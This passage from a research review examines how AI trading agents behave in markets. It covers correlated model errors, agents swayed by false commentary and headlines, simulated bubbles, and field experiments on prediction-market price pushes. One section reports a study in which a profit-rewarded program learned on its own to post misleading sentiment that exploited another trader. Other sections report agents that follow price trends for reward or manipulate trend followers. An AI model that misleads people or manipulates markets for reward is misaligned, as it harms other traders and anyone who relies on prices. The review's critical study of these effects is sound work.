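Begin and colleagues tried to make the agents less alike by varying the temperature (which controls how random a model's word choices are), by assigning each agent a role, such as sceptic or domain expert, and by combining different models. The table shows the temperature and role tests, in markets of ten honest Llama agents.

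| Agents | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings | 0.60 | 1.57 | 70.4% ± 5.9 |
| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 1.99 | 66.0% ± 3.5 |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.05 | 73.2% ± 5.2 |

Roles look best, since they reduced the correlation without an obvious drawback, but the differences in accuracy are within the margins of error. A lower correlation can mislead, as the temperature results show. When Begin and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 for all copies, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.21 and the effective number rose to 3.4, but accuracy dropped from 71% to 62%. Random word choice adds no facts about the question, though the more frequent splits between copies may help an onlooker judge how unsure the model is.

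Using different models reduced the correlation between agents' errors the most, from 0.68 between copies of the same model to 0.40 across four small models from different developers. Begin and colleagues estimated that ten agents from a mixture of Llama and Qwen2.5 were equivalent to about 2.3 independent agents. Their estimate appears to assume that every pair of agents combines two different models. With five agents of each model, 20 of the 45 pairs would be copies of the same model, and the average correlations would give an effective number of about 1.8.

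A much larger study, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), found even smaller gains. It used 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to questions about quantities that can only be estimated roughly. Averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had scattered evenly around the truth. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% relative to teams of one model, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the best single-model team.

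Fortuna and Bertalanič also let agents see each other's answers and revise them. Three rounds of revision reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the agents' shared error almost unchanged, so their growing agreement was not a sign of accuracy. A price that settles as agents watch each other's trades could be misleading in the same way.

### Similar models or difficult questions?

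Two agents may both get a question wrong because they think alike or because the question is hard for almost anyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two large collections of multiple-choice answers. Earlier researchers had found strongly correlated errors in these collections, using a baseline that ignored how hard each question was. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

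That doesn't settle the matter, because the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If all the models in a sample share a blind spot, the affected questions will just look hard. For example, when the sample contained only OpenAI models, their errors seemed unrelated, and the correlation appeared as models from other developers were added.

The same doubt applies to the figure of 0.70, and it is more serious there because TruthfulQA's questions target misconceptions that models pick up from human writing. Someone who relies on the market price is misled equally whether the models share a blind spot or the available evidence points the wrong way. Traders who think differently can correct a price distorted by a shared blind spot, but if the evidence is misleading, people are likely to make the same mistake as the models.

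Studies of real forecasting questions suggest that the problem extends beyond small models and trick questions. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 settled questions from Metaculus, without search, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Surprising outcomes explain part of this, but Spiro cites typical correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 between people in a crowd. Spiro found no clear sign in 179 questions that Metaculus forecasters had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT launched, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest influence.

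Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that newer models also resemble each other. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions, while Grok 4 differed more from the rest. Grok 4 ranked third of five forecasters on its own, but leaving it out of the best five-forecast team lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, on a scale where answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1. They chose the best team on the same questions used to score it and gave no margins of error, so the ranking is tentative.

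The most extreme agreement comes from daily stock recommendations. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded what Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek advised about 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three gave a Buy or Sell recommendation on the same stock, about 97% of the cases in calm markets were unanimous calls to buy. Their error correlation was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent models. However, Zhang excluded Hold recommendations, even when they dissented from the other models' advice, so the models probably disagreed more than these figures suggest.

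If AI models also decide how contracts settle, settlement could fail to correct the errors they share. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models in that role, each right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the models often failed on the same questions, so the vote was less accurate than that.

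### Does agreement grow with capability?

Ross and colleagues, at MIT and Harvard, looked for agreement in the trading decisions of seven models. They gave each model 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a stock's price and its fundamental value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They ran each scenario five times per model and averaged the trades.

Ross and colleagues separated the corrective part of each model's trades from the remainder by fitting a straight line whose slope is the number of extra shares the model buys for each extra dollar of underpricing. If the slope is 1.2, a $20 gap accounts for 24 shares, so if the model buys 30, the remainder is six. They then correlated these remainders for every pair of models.

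Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, while sharing a provider made no clear difference. Together, capability and a shared provider explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the measure of capability. The remainder of one model's trades had a variance of 0.021, and averaging over any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010. By this estimate, even a large mixed group of such models reduces the variance only about as much as two independent models would. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) extends this limit to a model of automated wealth managers in which using more providers does not reduce market-wide selling.

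The evidence on capability is weaker than the number of model pairs suggests. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data. The usual significance tests assume independent observations, so they will overstate the certainty here. The remainder is also not necessarily a mistake. If two models both respond sensibly to an analyst's report, or both reach a maximum order size when the gap is wide, their remainders will be correlated.

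Larger studies outside finance support the general pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. But Kim and colleagues also found more agreement between models from the same company on both of their question sets, so Ross and colleagues may have had too few pairs to detect this effect.

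### Sound information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues next let models trade in a simulated market for one stock. Its fundamental value began at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two thirds. The other participants were noise traders, who bought and sold at random. Each round, the price moved in proportion to net purchases. The models received the current price, recent prices, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the fundamental value.

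As models replaced noise traders, the price followed the value more closely. A price that never moved from $100 would have been wrong by about $10 on average. In markets with only model traders, the average error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively on a given gap between price and value, although Sonnet is the most capable of the three. Agreement helped here because the models shared an estimate close to the true value, but Ross and colleagues supplied that estimate, so the experiment does not test whether the agents could have discovered the value themselves.

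In the final experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of commentary each round. In the neutral version, the commentary was generic and pointed in different directions, and the models continued to correct the price. In the false version, all eight pieces claimed that the estimate of value was 25% to 30% too high. If the estimate is $120 and the price is $100, for example, the agent should buy. But an agent that accepts the false commentary values the stock at only $92 to $96, so it sells.

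The average pricing error rose with the proportion of model traders. With only model traders, it reached five to seven times the baseline, which Ross and colleagues describe as the error with noise traders alone. With neutral commentary, every trade the models made had moved the price towards the asset's value. With false commentary, 68% of Gemini's trades did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Independent mistakes would have partly cancelled out, but here each additional agent sold for the same reason.

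However, the commentary not only gave agents false information but also told them to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily the models followed instructions in their prompts. The agents also faced unanimous claims in every round and could not check them. Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times, which is enough to establish such a large effect in this market but not to estimate its size in others.

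### One headline and newer models

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested newer models with false news that contained no trading advice. They told GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash that each held 300 shares in a company, then gave them one unsourced report that regulators were investigating its accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding.

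Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which agents traded with the probabilities they had measured. Without agents, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price fell at least 5% below the stock's value in 2% of runs. With 200 agents it did so in 92% of runs, and with 300 agents it did so in every run, whichever of the three models was used. The agents all sold within four minutes, faster than the traders who knew the stock's value could buy. Those traders brought the price back within minutes, whereas the commentary in the other simulation never stopped.

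The choice of model can greatly change how agents respond to false news. When Wang and Saxena replayed a hacked news agency post from 2013 and a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 cases, usually because the news was unconfirmed, so these hoaxes had no effect on a market of Luna agents. But Luna sold every time in response to a fake company press release.

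DeepSeek agents also responded to the price itself, often selling after a sharp fall if their position was already losing money. In runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, a large sell order that alone would have lowered the price by 2.6% led to a fall of at least 5% in 94% of runs. The first sales lowered the price, which prompted more sales. Luna agents did not trade on price changes alone, and they did not change the size of the original fall.

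### How many opinions does the price contain?

That last experiment contains a feedback loop, but correlated errors can arise without one. Begin and colleagues' agents made much the same mistakes when they answered alone. The false commentary in Ross and colleagues' market came from outside and did not depend on the price. Reflexivity begins when someone treats the resulting price as evidence, and how much evidence the price contains depends on how correlated the errors are.

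Suppose ten agents are each right 70% of the time on questions with two equally likely answers, and all ten choose the same one. If their errors are independent, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 that they are right. If the correlation between their errors is 0.70, a standard model of correlated voters, which Zhang also uses, gives odds of only 3.6 to 1, or a probability of 78%. An onlooker who treats the ten accounts as independent opinions will be almost certain of an answer that has a 22% chance of being wrong.

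If that onlooker buys until the price reflects this certainty, the price the next trader sees will include the error. A trader with different information might doubt the price and sell. Another copy of the same model is less able to do so, because it would probably have chosen the same answer without seeing the market, and the price will look like independent confirmation.

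## Simulated markets: bubbles, trend following and posts

In the simulations described so far, the errors started in the models or in false news, and the price mostly passed them on. Errors can also arise in the market itself when traders forecast the price and their forecasts then set it. Economists have long studied this loop with human volunteers, and recent experiments replace the volunteers with language models.

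### A price made of forecasts

Cars Hommes and colleagues published the best-known version of this experiment in 2008. Economists call the design "learning to forecast". Six volunteers each advised an imaginary pension fund about one risky asset for 50 periods. In every period they forecast the asset's price one period ahead, and a computer worked out the current price from their six forecasts:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05.

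The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects the 5% interest the fund could earn on cash. The volunteers knew both figures, but not the equation or how many other people were forecasting. They also had to forecast the next price before seeing the current one, so each forecast was two periods beyond the last price they knew.

The asset's fundamental value is 60, because a dividend of 3 is 5% of 60. If everybody forecasts 60, the price is 63/1.05, which is 60 again. The same equation can be rearranged as

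price now = 0.952 × average forecast + 0.048 × 60,

so the price depends 95% on what people expect and 5% on what the asset is worth.

The payment rule rewarded forecasters for agreeing with one another, whether or not they were right about the value. A forecaster could earn up to 1,300 points per period, and the reward fell with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of 7. If all six forecasters always forecast 70, the price is 69.5 and each earns 1,294 points. If one of them works out the true value, 60, and forecasts that instead, the price falls only to 67.9. That forecaster misses by 7.9 and earns nothing, while the other five still earn almost 1,200 points each.

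Trend following makes the price move. Suppose the price has just risen from 60 to 62, and all six forecasters expect it to keep rising by 2 per period. They forecast 66 two periods ahead, which makes the current price 65.7. The latest rise is now 3.7, so they forecast 73.1 and the price becomes 72.5. The next three prices are 84.9, 107.2 and 147.6. The forecasters were right that the price would rise and wrong only in expecting too small a rise, so they learn to extrapolate more boldly.

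If forecasters are more cautious and add only half of the latest change to the last price, the price peaks at 63.1 and drifts back towards 60. Under this kind of rule, a deviation from 60 dies out if forecasters add less than 1.05 times the latest change and grows if they add more.

Hommes and colleagues did not accept forecasts above 1,000, and volunteers learned of this limit only if they tried to exceed it. Five of the six human markets still produced a bubble. The peak price averaged about 790, or 13 times the asset's value.

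### Which language models produced bubbles

*Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 language models, using six copies of one model in each market. It counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. The table compares eight of the models with the human volunteers. The peak prices are calculated from the paper's figures for average overpricing.

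| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO 3 7B Think | 100% | 954 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 | 2.7 |
| Human volunteers | 83% | 790 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 95 | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 | – |

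The other seven models produced no bubbles, although most made biased forecasts. With four of the five models that did produce bubbles, the price took at least twice as long to halve as it did with people, so anyone relying on it would have been misled for longer.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that bubbles need a model of middling ability that also makes bold forecasts. Weak models barely extrapolate, while the strongest calculate the asset's value and forecast that. One test supports this directly, since Qwen3-14B produced bubbles when it reasoned step by step but not when the experimenters switched its reasoning off. However, o3 is an exception, because it was a strong model for its time and still inflated the price in every run.

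When asked, some of the models (o3, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1) could also identify the experiment, and Gemini sometimes cited the price equation, which its instructions did not contain. Saxena and colleagues doubt that memory explains their main results, because no model could recall how high the original bubbles had risen. But Gemini forecast exactly 60 in every period, and recognising a textbook problem would make that easier. A harder test would use an asset whose value takes more than one line of arithmetic to work out.

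### Advanced models among trend followers

When six copies of a model all calculate the value and forecast it, the price matches their forecasts, so the forecasts stay the same. Saxena and colleagues next put six different models in one market. Two had produced bubbles on their own, two had stayed at or near 60, and two had done neither. About half of the 50 runs produced a bubble, though only a third of the forecasts came from the bubble-forming models. In six runs the market was fairly calm for 25 periods, then became volatile.

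The models that had the value must also have forecast prices above it. If two of the six had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed 660, but the peaks were well above that.

Saxena and colleagues put one advanced model, either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash, in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both advanced models began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini then earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents in its market. GPT-5 Mini earned 320, compared with 406 for the Qwen agents in its market.

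The models' written justifications suggest a reason. Gemini tried to predict what the others would forecast, whereas GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with the asset's value for longer. This explanation is less certain than the earnings, because an agent's stated reasons can differ from the process behind its trade, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of trading agents, *AI Agent Observability in Finance*.

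Saxena and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe Gemini as exploiting the simpler agents. Agents earn points for accurate forecasts, and one agent's points don't come out of another's. The Qwen agents earned only slightly less alongside Gemini than alongside GPT-5 Mini. Gemini's effect on the price is more important. It made the bubble steeper, but the price also came down sooner. With six Qwen agents, a bubble took 6.6 periods to reach its peak and 8.6 to lose half its height. Replacing one of them with Gemini shortened these times to 6.1 and 5.9, while replacing it with GPT-5 Mini lengthened them to 9.2 and 9.2.

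Gemini and GPT-5 Mini had already worked out the value, so they followed the price because that paid better, not because they needed information from it. Making agents better at judging value would not help much in a market where following the price is more profitable.

### Why other agents priced close to value

An earlier experiment found much calmer markets. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had agents buy and sell an asset instead of forecasting its price. Each market contained 20 copies of one model, each starting with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each round, and cash earned 5%. After 30 rounds the experimenters bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share was worth 14 throughout.

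The table gives the price's typical distance from 14, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error that Henning and colleagues report.

| Traders | Typical distance from value |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People (average price of 19 markets) | 20.7 |

Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 produced bubbles, though small compared with those human traders produce, and Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the asset too low. When all six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets, and the third had a bubble.

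One likely reason for the difference is what the agents knew about value. In the last round of Henning and colleagues' market, a share bought for 20 would return 14.7 on average, while 20 kept as cash would grow to 21. An agent that works backwards from that round has no reason to ever pay more than 14, unless it expects to resell to a less careful buyer. Saxena and colleagues' agents could calculate a value of 60, but nobody ever offered to pay it.

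How the price forms also matters. In a trading market, an agent that thinks the price is too high can sell, which lowers the price and earns a profit if the agent is right. Buyers can push the price up only as far as their cash allows. In the forecasting market, the price follows the average forecast without anyone having to spend money, and a forecaster who insists on the true value earns nothing until the others agree.

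These differences don't fully explain the contrast. The two studies also tested different models, which may account for some of it. The human traders had the same guaranteed final payment of 14, yet their prices were far off. A known final payment steadies the price only if traders reason from it, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o seem to have done better than people. Running the same models in both designs would show how much of the contrast comes from the design and how much from the models.

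### When agents also post

In both experiments, the agents influenced one another only through the price. *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a forum where agents write posts and vote on each other's posts. In its main simulation, 100 GPT-4o agents trade ten Chinese share indexes over five simulated months of 2023. They read real news from that period, and their orders set the prices. Each agent's profile comes from data on real investors and includes habits such as selling winners early and holding on to losers.

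Agents mostly see posts from others that have recently traded in the same industries. An agent that has been buying bank shares will therefore see posts from others that have been trading them too. Those agents may have been reacting to the same news item, so the first agent risks counting that news twice.

Yang and colleagues tracked the agents' mood by having GPT-4o score each agent's stated beliefs every day. The scores and the price rose together and later fell together. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a self-fulfilling prophecy in which optimism led to buying, the rise in price strengthened the optimism, and the market collapsed when prices were too far above value.

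That account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly this joint movement. The belief score includes the agent's view of recent price trends and of other investors' mood, so it would rise with the price even if beliefs had no effect on trading. Comparing the market with one that had no forum, or one where agents couldn't see prices, would show which channel drove the bubble, but Yang and colleagues report neither comparison.

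Their test with rumours is more convincing because they changed one thing and compared the results. Every day they sent important news to the best-connected agents, and in a second version they replaced some of it with negative rumours. With the rumours, the ratio of sales to purchases rose from 0.495 to 0.997, the agents valued the shares 27.5% lower, and prices dropped sharply. As with the shared false commentary in the previous section, the falsehood came from outside the market, but here the agents could pass it on in their own words.

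Yang and colleagues also ran a version with 1,000 agents, in which the simulated index followed the real one closely. This run tested realism and provides no further evidence about bubbles. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the agents received real news from the months being simulated, and GPT-4o's training data covers most of those months.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, later tested TwinMarket's design with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, over six trading days. Increasing the number of agents from 50 to 500 did not steadily bring prices closer to the real ones. The written personalities did not reliably produce the intended behavior either. When Cao and colleagues changed the prompt to make one type of investor more cautious, its average order rose from 0.9% of its wealth to 3.7%. They were promoting a rival design and used a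 weaker model, but the result is a reason to doubt that agents with different written personalities will trade as differently as their descriptions suggest.

### A program that learned to mislead

Agents in TwinMarket post because the simulation includes posting, but a trader may also post to move the price. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) examined whether a program would discover this tactic without being told. The program learned to trade by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), and its only reward was the growth in its portfolio. It could also choose the tone of posts that a language model wrote for a simulated feed. Another trader read the feed and bought or sold according to its overall mood.

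Byrd ran 180 trials in which the program could post and 180 in which it could only trade, using recorded orders for eight US shares and one fund. When the program could post, its average profit rose by 50%, from about $533 to $803 a day, and it was higher in seven of the nine securities. The sentiment trader's losses grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the program had learned to use its posts to influence the sentiment trader profitably, although nobody had told it to mislead anyone.

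The dollar amounts complicate this account, because the program gained an extra $270 a day while the sentiment trader lost only about $2.50 more. Most of the gain must have come from luck or from trades against the recorded orders, perhaps at prices the misled trader had helped to move. If the trials were independent, the gain is only about 1.4 times its standard error, because profits varied widely between trials. The comparison should be somewhat more reliable than that, since both sets of trials used the same trading days. Byrd also tested the program on the same hour of data it had trained on.

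The sentiment trader could not learn, so it kept trading on the feed however much it lost. Byrd suggests replacing it with a trader that learns, which would probably come to ignore misleading posts. In Galanis's markets, the agents knew that the comments came from competitors, and the comments had no detectable effect on accuracy. Byrd's study suggests that a program rewarded only for profit can end up shaping what others read, but how much the program benefits is still uncertain.

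### Speculators who plan for trend followers

Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, with Yan Ji, have studied programs that profit from trend followers through trading alone. The simulated speculators in Goldstein (2026), *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, learn by Q-learning, in which each one keeps a table of the expected profit from every action in every situation and updates it after each trade. They are not language models and can't communicate with one another.

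In a first set of experiments, the speculators received private information about an asset's value and learned to trade on only part of it. A speculator that trades aggressively on good news moves the price and reduces the others' profits, so they all earn more if each holds back. When the market had little random trading, they continued to hold back because they had learned that a large price move would set off aggressive trading by the others. When there was a lot of random trading, some had stopped making bold trades after bad luck. Goldstein calls these cases "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity", respectively. In both, the price contained less information than it would have if the speculators had competed, although there was no bubble.

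In the later experiments, speculators could plan ahead, anticipating how a trade now would change their opportunities later. The experiments also added trend followers, investors who buy because the price has risen. When the asset's value went up, the planning speculators bought until the price was too high, then sold as it fell back, and the trend followers lost money to them. Speculators that could only react to past results did not do this.

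*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why joint manipulation of this kind should be difficult to sustain. Once the price is far too high, every speculator has an incentive to sell before the others. If one speculator fails to do its part early on, no large bubble forms, so the others have little opportunity to punish it. The planning programs overcame both obstacles by learning to respond to particular price moves. Dou reports that they settled on these destabilising strategies when trend following was strong. The result therefore depends on traders whom the experimenters programmed to chase prices. If people or AI agents learn to stop chasing prices, the strategy loses its source of profit.

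### What changes when a contract settles at 0 or 1

Prices in a prediction market can't rise to 13 times the true value unless that value is very low. Because the price can't exceed 1, a contract with a true probability of 0.30 can trade at no more than 3.3 times its value. This limit also weakens the reason to join a bubble, because a buyer at 0.90 can gain at most 10 cents and may lose 90. Saxena and colleagues note that fully rational forecasters should return to 60 as soon as they learn that forecasts can't exceed 1,000, because nobody has a reason to hold the asset if the bubble must stop growing. Prediction-market traders know their upper limit from the start. Still, a price of 0.70 on an event with a 30% chance is a serious error for anyone who relies on it.

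Settlement matters more than the limit, and the price equation from the forecasting experiment shows why. Suppose that a share s of the money in a prediction market bets on the next price and plans to sell before settlement. The rest bets on the outcome and knows the true probability. By analogy with the earlier equation,

price now = s × average forecast of the next price + (1 − s) × true probability.

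Suppose the true probability is 0.30 and a chance purchase moves the price from 0.30 to 0.32. The short-term traders extend the latest change two periods ahead, as the forecasters did in the first example. With s at 0.95, the next prices are 0.36, 0.42, 0.55, 0.77 and 0.97. With s at 0.40, the price stays within 2.4 points of 0.30. Under this rule, deviations die out if s is below one half and grow if it is above.

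Real traders don't know the true probability, so the model makes the second group look better than it would in practice. But it suggests that trouble is more likely in contracts far from settlement. Few traders plan to sell a contract early if it settles tomorrow, but most may plan to if it settles in two years, because holding it ties up money for so long. Agents trading these distant contracts would have to forecast one another, much as they did in Saxena and colleagues' market. Henning and colleagues' market is the better guide for contracts close to settlement.

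The Wharton strategy could also work in principle. Suppose an LMSR market with b at 100 has a price of 0.50, and news raises the true probability to 0.60. Speculators who buy until the price reaches 0.60 and then hold can expect to earn $2.01. If they instead buy until it reaches 0.70, and trend followers then raise it to 0.80, the speculators can sell everything and make $10.01 whatever the outcome. The followers will have paid $40.55 for shares worth $32.34 on average. If nobody follows, the speculators can sell for what they paid, less fees. A better-informed trader who sells at 0.80 and waits for settlement can expect to make up to 20 cents a share. Q-learning agents also need a great deal of practice. A one-time election offers very little, but platforms list contracts on the weather and on asset prices every day.

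Settlement may protect traders less against false posts than against misleading price trends. Price trends mislead only those who trade on them, but a convincing false post can change what traders believe about the event itself, including those who plan to hold their contracts until settlement. Those traders learn they were wrong only when the contract settles. How much this matters outside a simulation depends partly on whether news outlets and other readers repeat such posts.

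Finally, some contracts settle on a market price, such as Kalshi's contracts on whether Bitcoin will be above a certain level at a certain time. If trading agents read the odds on such a contract as a forecast and buy Bitcoin when the odds rise, their purchases help bring about the outcome. The forecasters in Hommes and colleagues' experiment likewise raised the price by expecting it to rise, but here the raised price would also determine the contract's payout.

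## Field studies: how long a wrong price lasts and who repeats it

The designer of a simulation decides who trades and how they respond to the price. On a real platform, traders may correct a wrong price, adopt it or never look at it. Most field data don't separate people from programs, so the evidence mostly describes people and programs together.

### Pushing 817 prices at random

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran the experiment that best measures how quickly traders correct an error. They used Manifold, a play-money platform where users could convert winnings into charitable donations at 100 units to the dollar. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they picked 817 Yes/No markets with at least ten traders each and randomly assigned them to three groups. They bought Yes shares in the first group until each market's price rose by 5 points, bought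 No shares in the second until each price fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. They recorded every price hourly for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

The pushes created a 10-point gap between the average prices of the first two groups. Because the markets were assigned to groups at random, a gap that remains weeks later is very likely due to the pushes.

| Time since the push | Gap between the groups | Share of the push remaining | 95% interval for the gap |
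|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% | 6.6 to 8.4 |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% | 5.1 to 8.6 |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% | 2.9 to 8.2 |

In the 771 markets that had not settled by day 60, the gap was 5.9 points. Economists had mostly believed that other traders reverse such pushes almost immediately. An earlier experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets supported that view, but it involved only 15 bets in two related markets.

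These errors would hardly show up in a platform's accuracy record. If a price was right before the push, an error of 3.7 points a week later adds only 0.0014 to its expected Brier score. Prices on Manifold match outcomes well on average, but many could still be a few points off for months.

Some markets recovered faster than others. The next table gives the gap after one week, again out of an original 10 points.

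| Market feature | With the feature | Without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question also on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.096 |
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
| Number of comments at or above the median | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| Total volume at or above the median | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

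All five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but only the one for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level. They did not assign these features at random, so a market on Metaculus may have recovered faster for some other reason, such as better-informed traders. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the push remained after a week.

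In late 2024 Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of them, with pushes of 4 points. The gap fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, so 58% of the push remained. These markets seem to have recovered faster than the play-money ones, but the interval around the 4.6-point estimate runs from about 1.8 to 7.5 points. The experiment ended when Manifold closed the new markets in February 2025.

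### Belief or neglect?

A wrong price can last because traders adopt it, or because correcting it is not worth anyone's time. On Manifold, the reward for correcting a price was small. Its automated market maker holds a stock of Yes shares and a stock of No shares and, in a market that opens at 50%, keeps the product of the two constant. With 1,000 of each in stock, raising the price from 50% to 55% costs 105.5 units, or about $1.06. If the right price is 50%, a trader who pushes it back can expect to earn 5 units, or five cents. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a push would have cost more than $2, so the reward in the markets they used with prices near 50% was at most about ten cents.

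In the dollar markets, Rasooly and Rozzi spent an average of $15.72 per push. By the same arithmetic, the reward for undoing a push was about 60 cents if the price was near 50%. That may be one reason for the faster recovery, along with the heavier trading they point to.

Their own model also produces lasting errors even when traders don't treat the price as evidence. It has 11 traders with limited wealth, some aversion to risk and widely differing beliefs. After an outsider pushes the price up, each trader wants slightly fewer Yes shares or slightly more No shares, but none will risk enough to undo the whole push. Only 40% of it disappears, although no trader has changed their mind. If traders give the market price a weight of 0.8, as in the deference model, only 16% disappears. With 61 traders who give the price no weight, 82% of the push disappears.

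The timing of the recovery suggests neglect in many markets. If every market had lost a quarter of its error each week, only 29% of the push would have remained after 30 days, but 69% did. The recovery would have slowed this way if traders corrected the busy markets within days and hardly anyone visited the rest. In most of the 817 markets, nobody had traded during the 24 hours before the push. The Metaculus result is the best sign that belief in the wrong price mattered too, because a second source of odds gives traders a reason to doubt the first.

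Most of each price push on Manifold was still there a week later, even though programs that look for mispriced contracts do much of the trading there.

### Why racetrack odds recovered within minutes

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) found almost no effect from a similar experiment. Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on horses at racetracks, then cancelled them before the race, and compared each horse with another at similar odds that Camerer had not bet on. The bets visibly changed the odds and drew slightly more money to the chosen horses, but the net effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. Rasooly and Rozzi report that Camerer cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes and that the bets' effect vanished within about 20.

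The main difference is that the racetrack bets were cancelled, while the Manifold experimenters left theirs in place. Racetrack odds depend on each horse's share of all the money bet. Suppose a race has attracted $20,000, of which $4,000 is on one horse. A $1,000 bet raises that horse's share from 20% to 23.8%, and cancelling the bet returns it to 20% unless other people have reacted. If other bettors ignored every experimental bet, the effect would therefore disappear at the racetrack but be permanent on Manifold.

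The two results barely conflict if they are read as answers to different questions, and neither experiment found much herding. Camerer measured whether other bettors follow a large bet, and found that on balance they did not. His explanation is that some bettors took the bet as information while others didn't, and their reactions roughly cancelled out. Rasooly and Rozzi measured whether other traders reverse a push to the price, and found that they reversed about a quarter of it within a week.

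Other differences probably mattered. A race settles within minutes, so a bettor who spots generous odds is paid almost immediately. Races also happen every day, and Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that regular bettors broadly agree on what the odds should be. In their model, pushes fade faster when traders agree.

### Which prices reach the news

A wrong price does more harm if other people repeat it. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) examines which price moves journalists quote. Ibrahim and Zaki define a dislocation as a move of at least five points that comes with a burst of buying or selling in one direction. The burst must rank in the top 10% for that market over the previous 30 days. They left out the last 48 hours before settlement, when prices converge on the outcome anyway. They found 44,976 dislocations in 9,590 Polymarket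 markets during 2024 and 2025. A dislocation may be a mistake or an attempt at manipulation, but it may equally be a sensible response to news.

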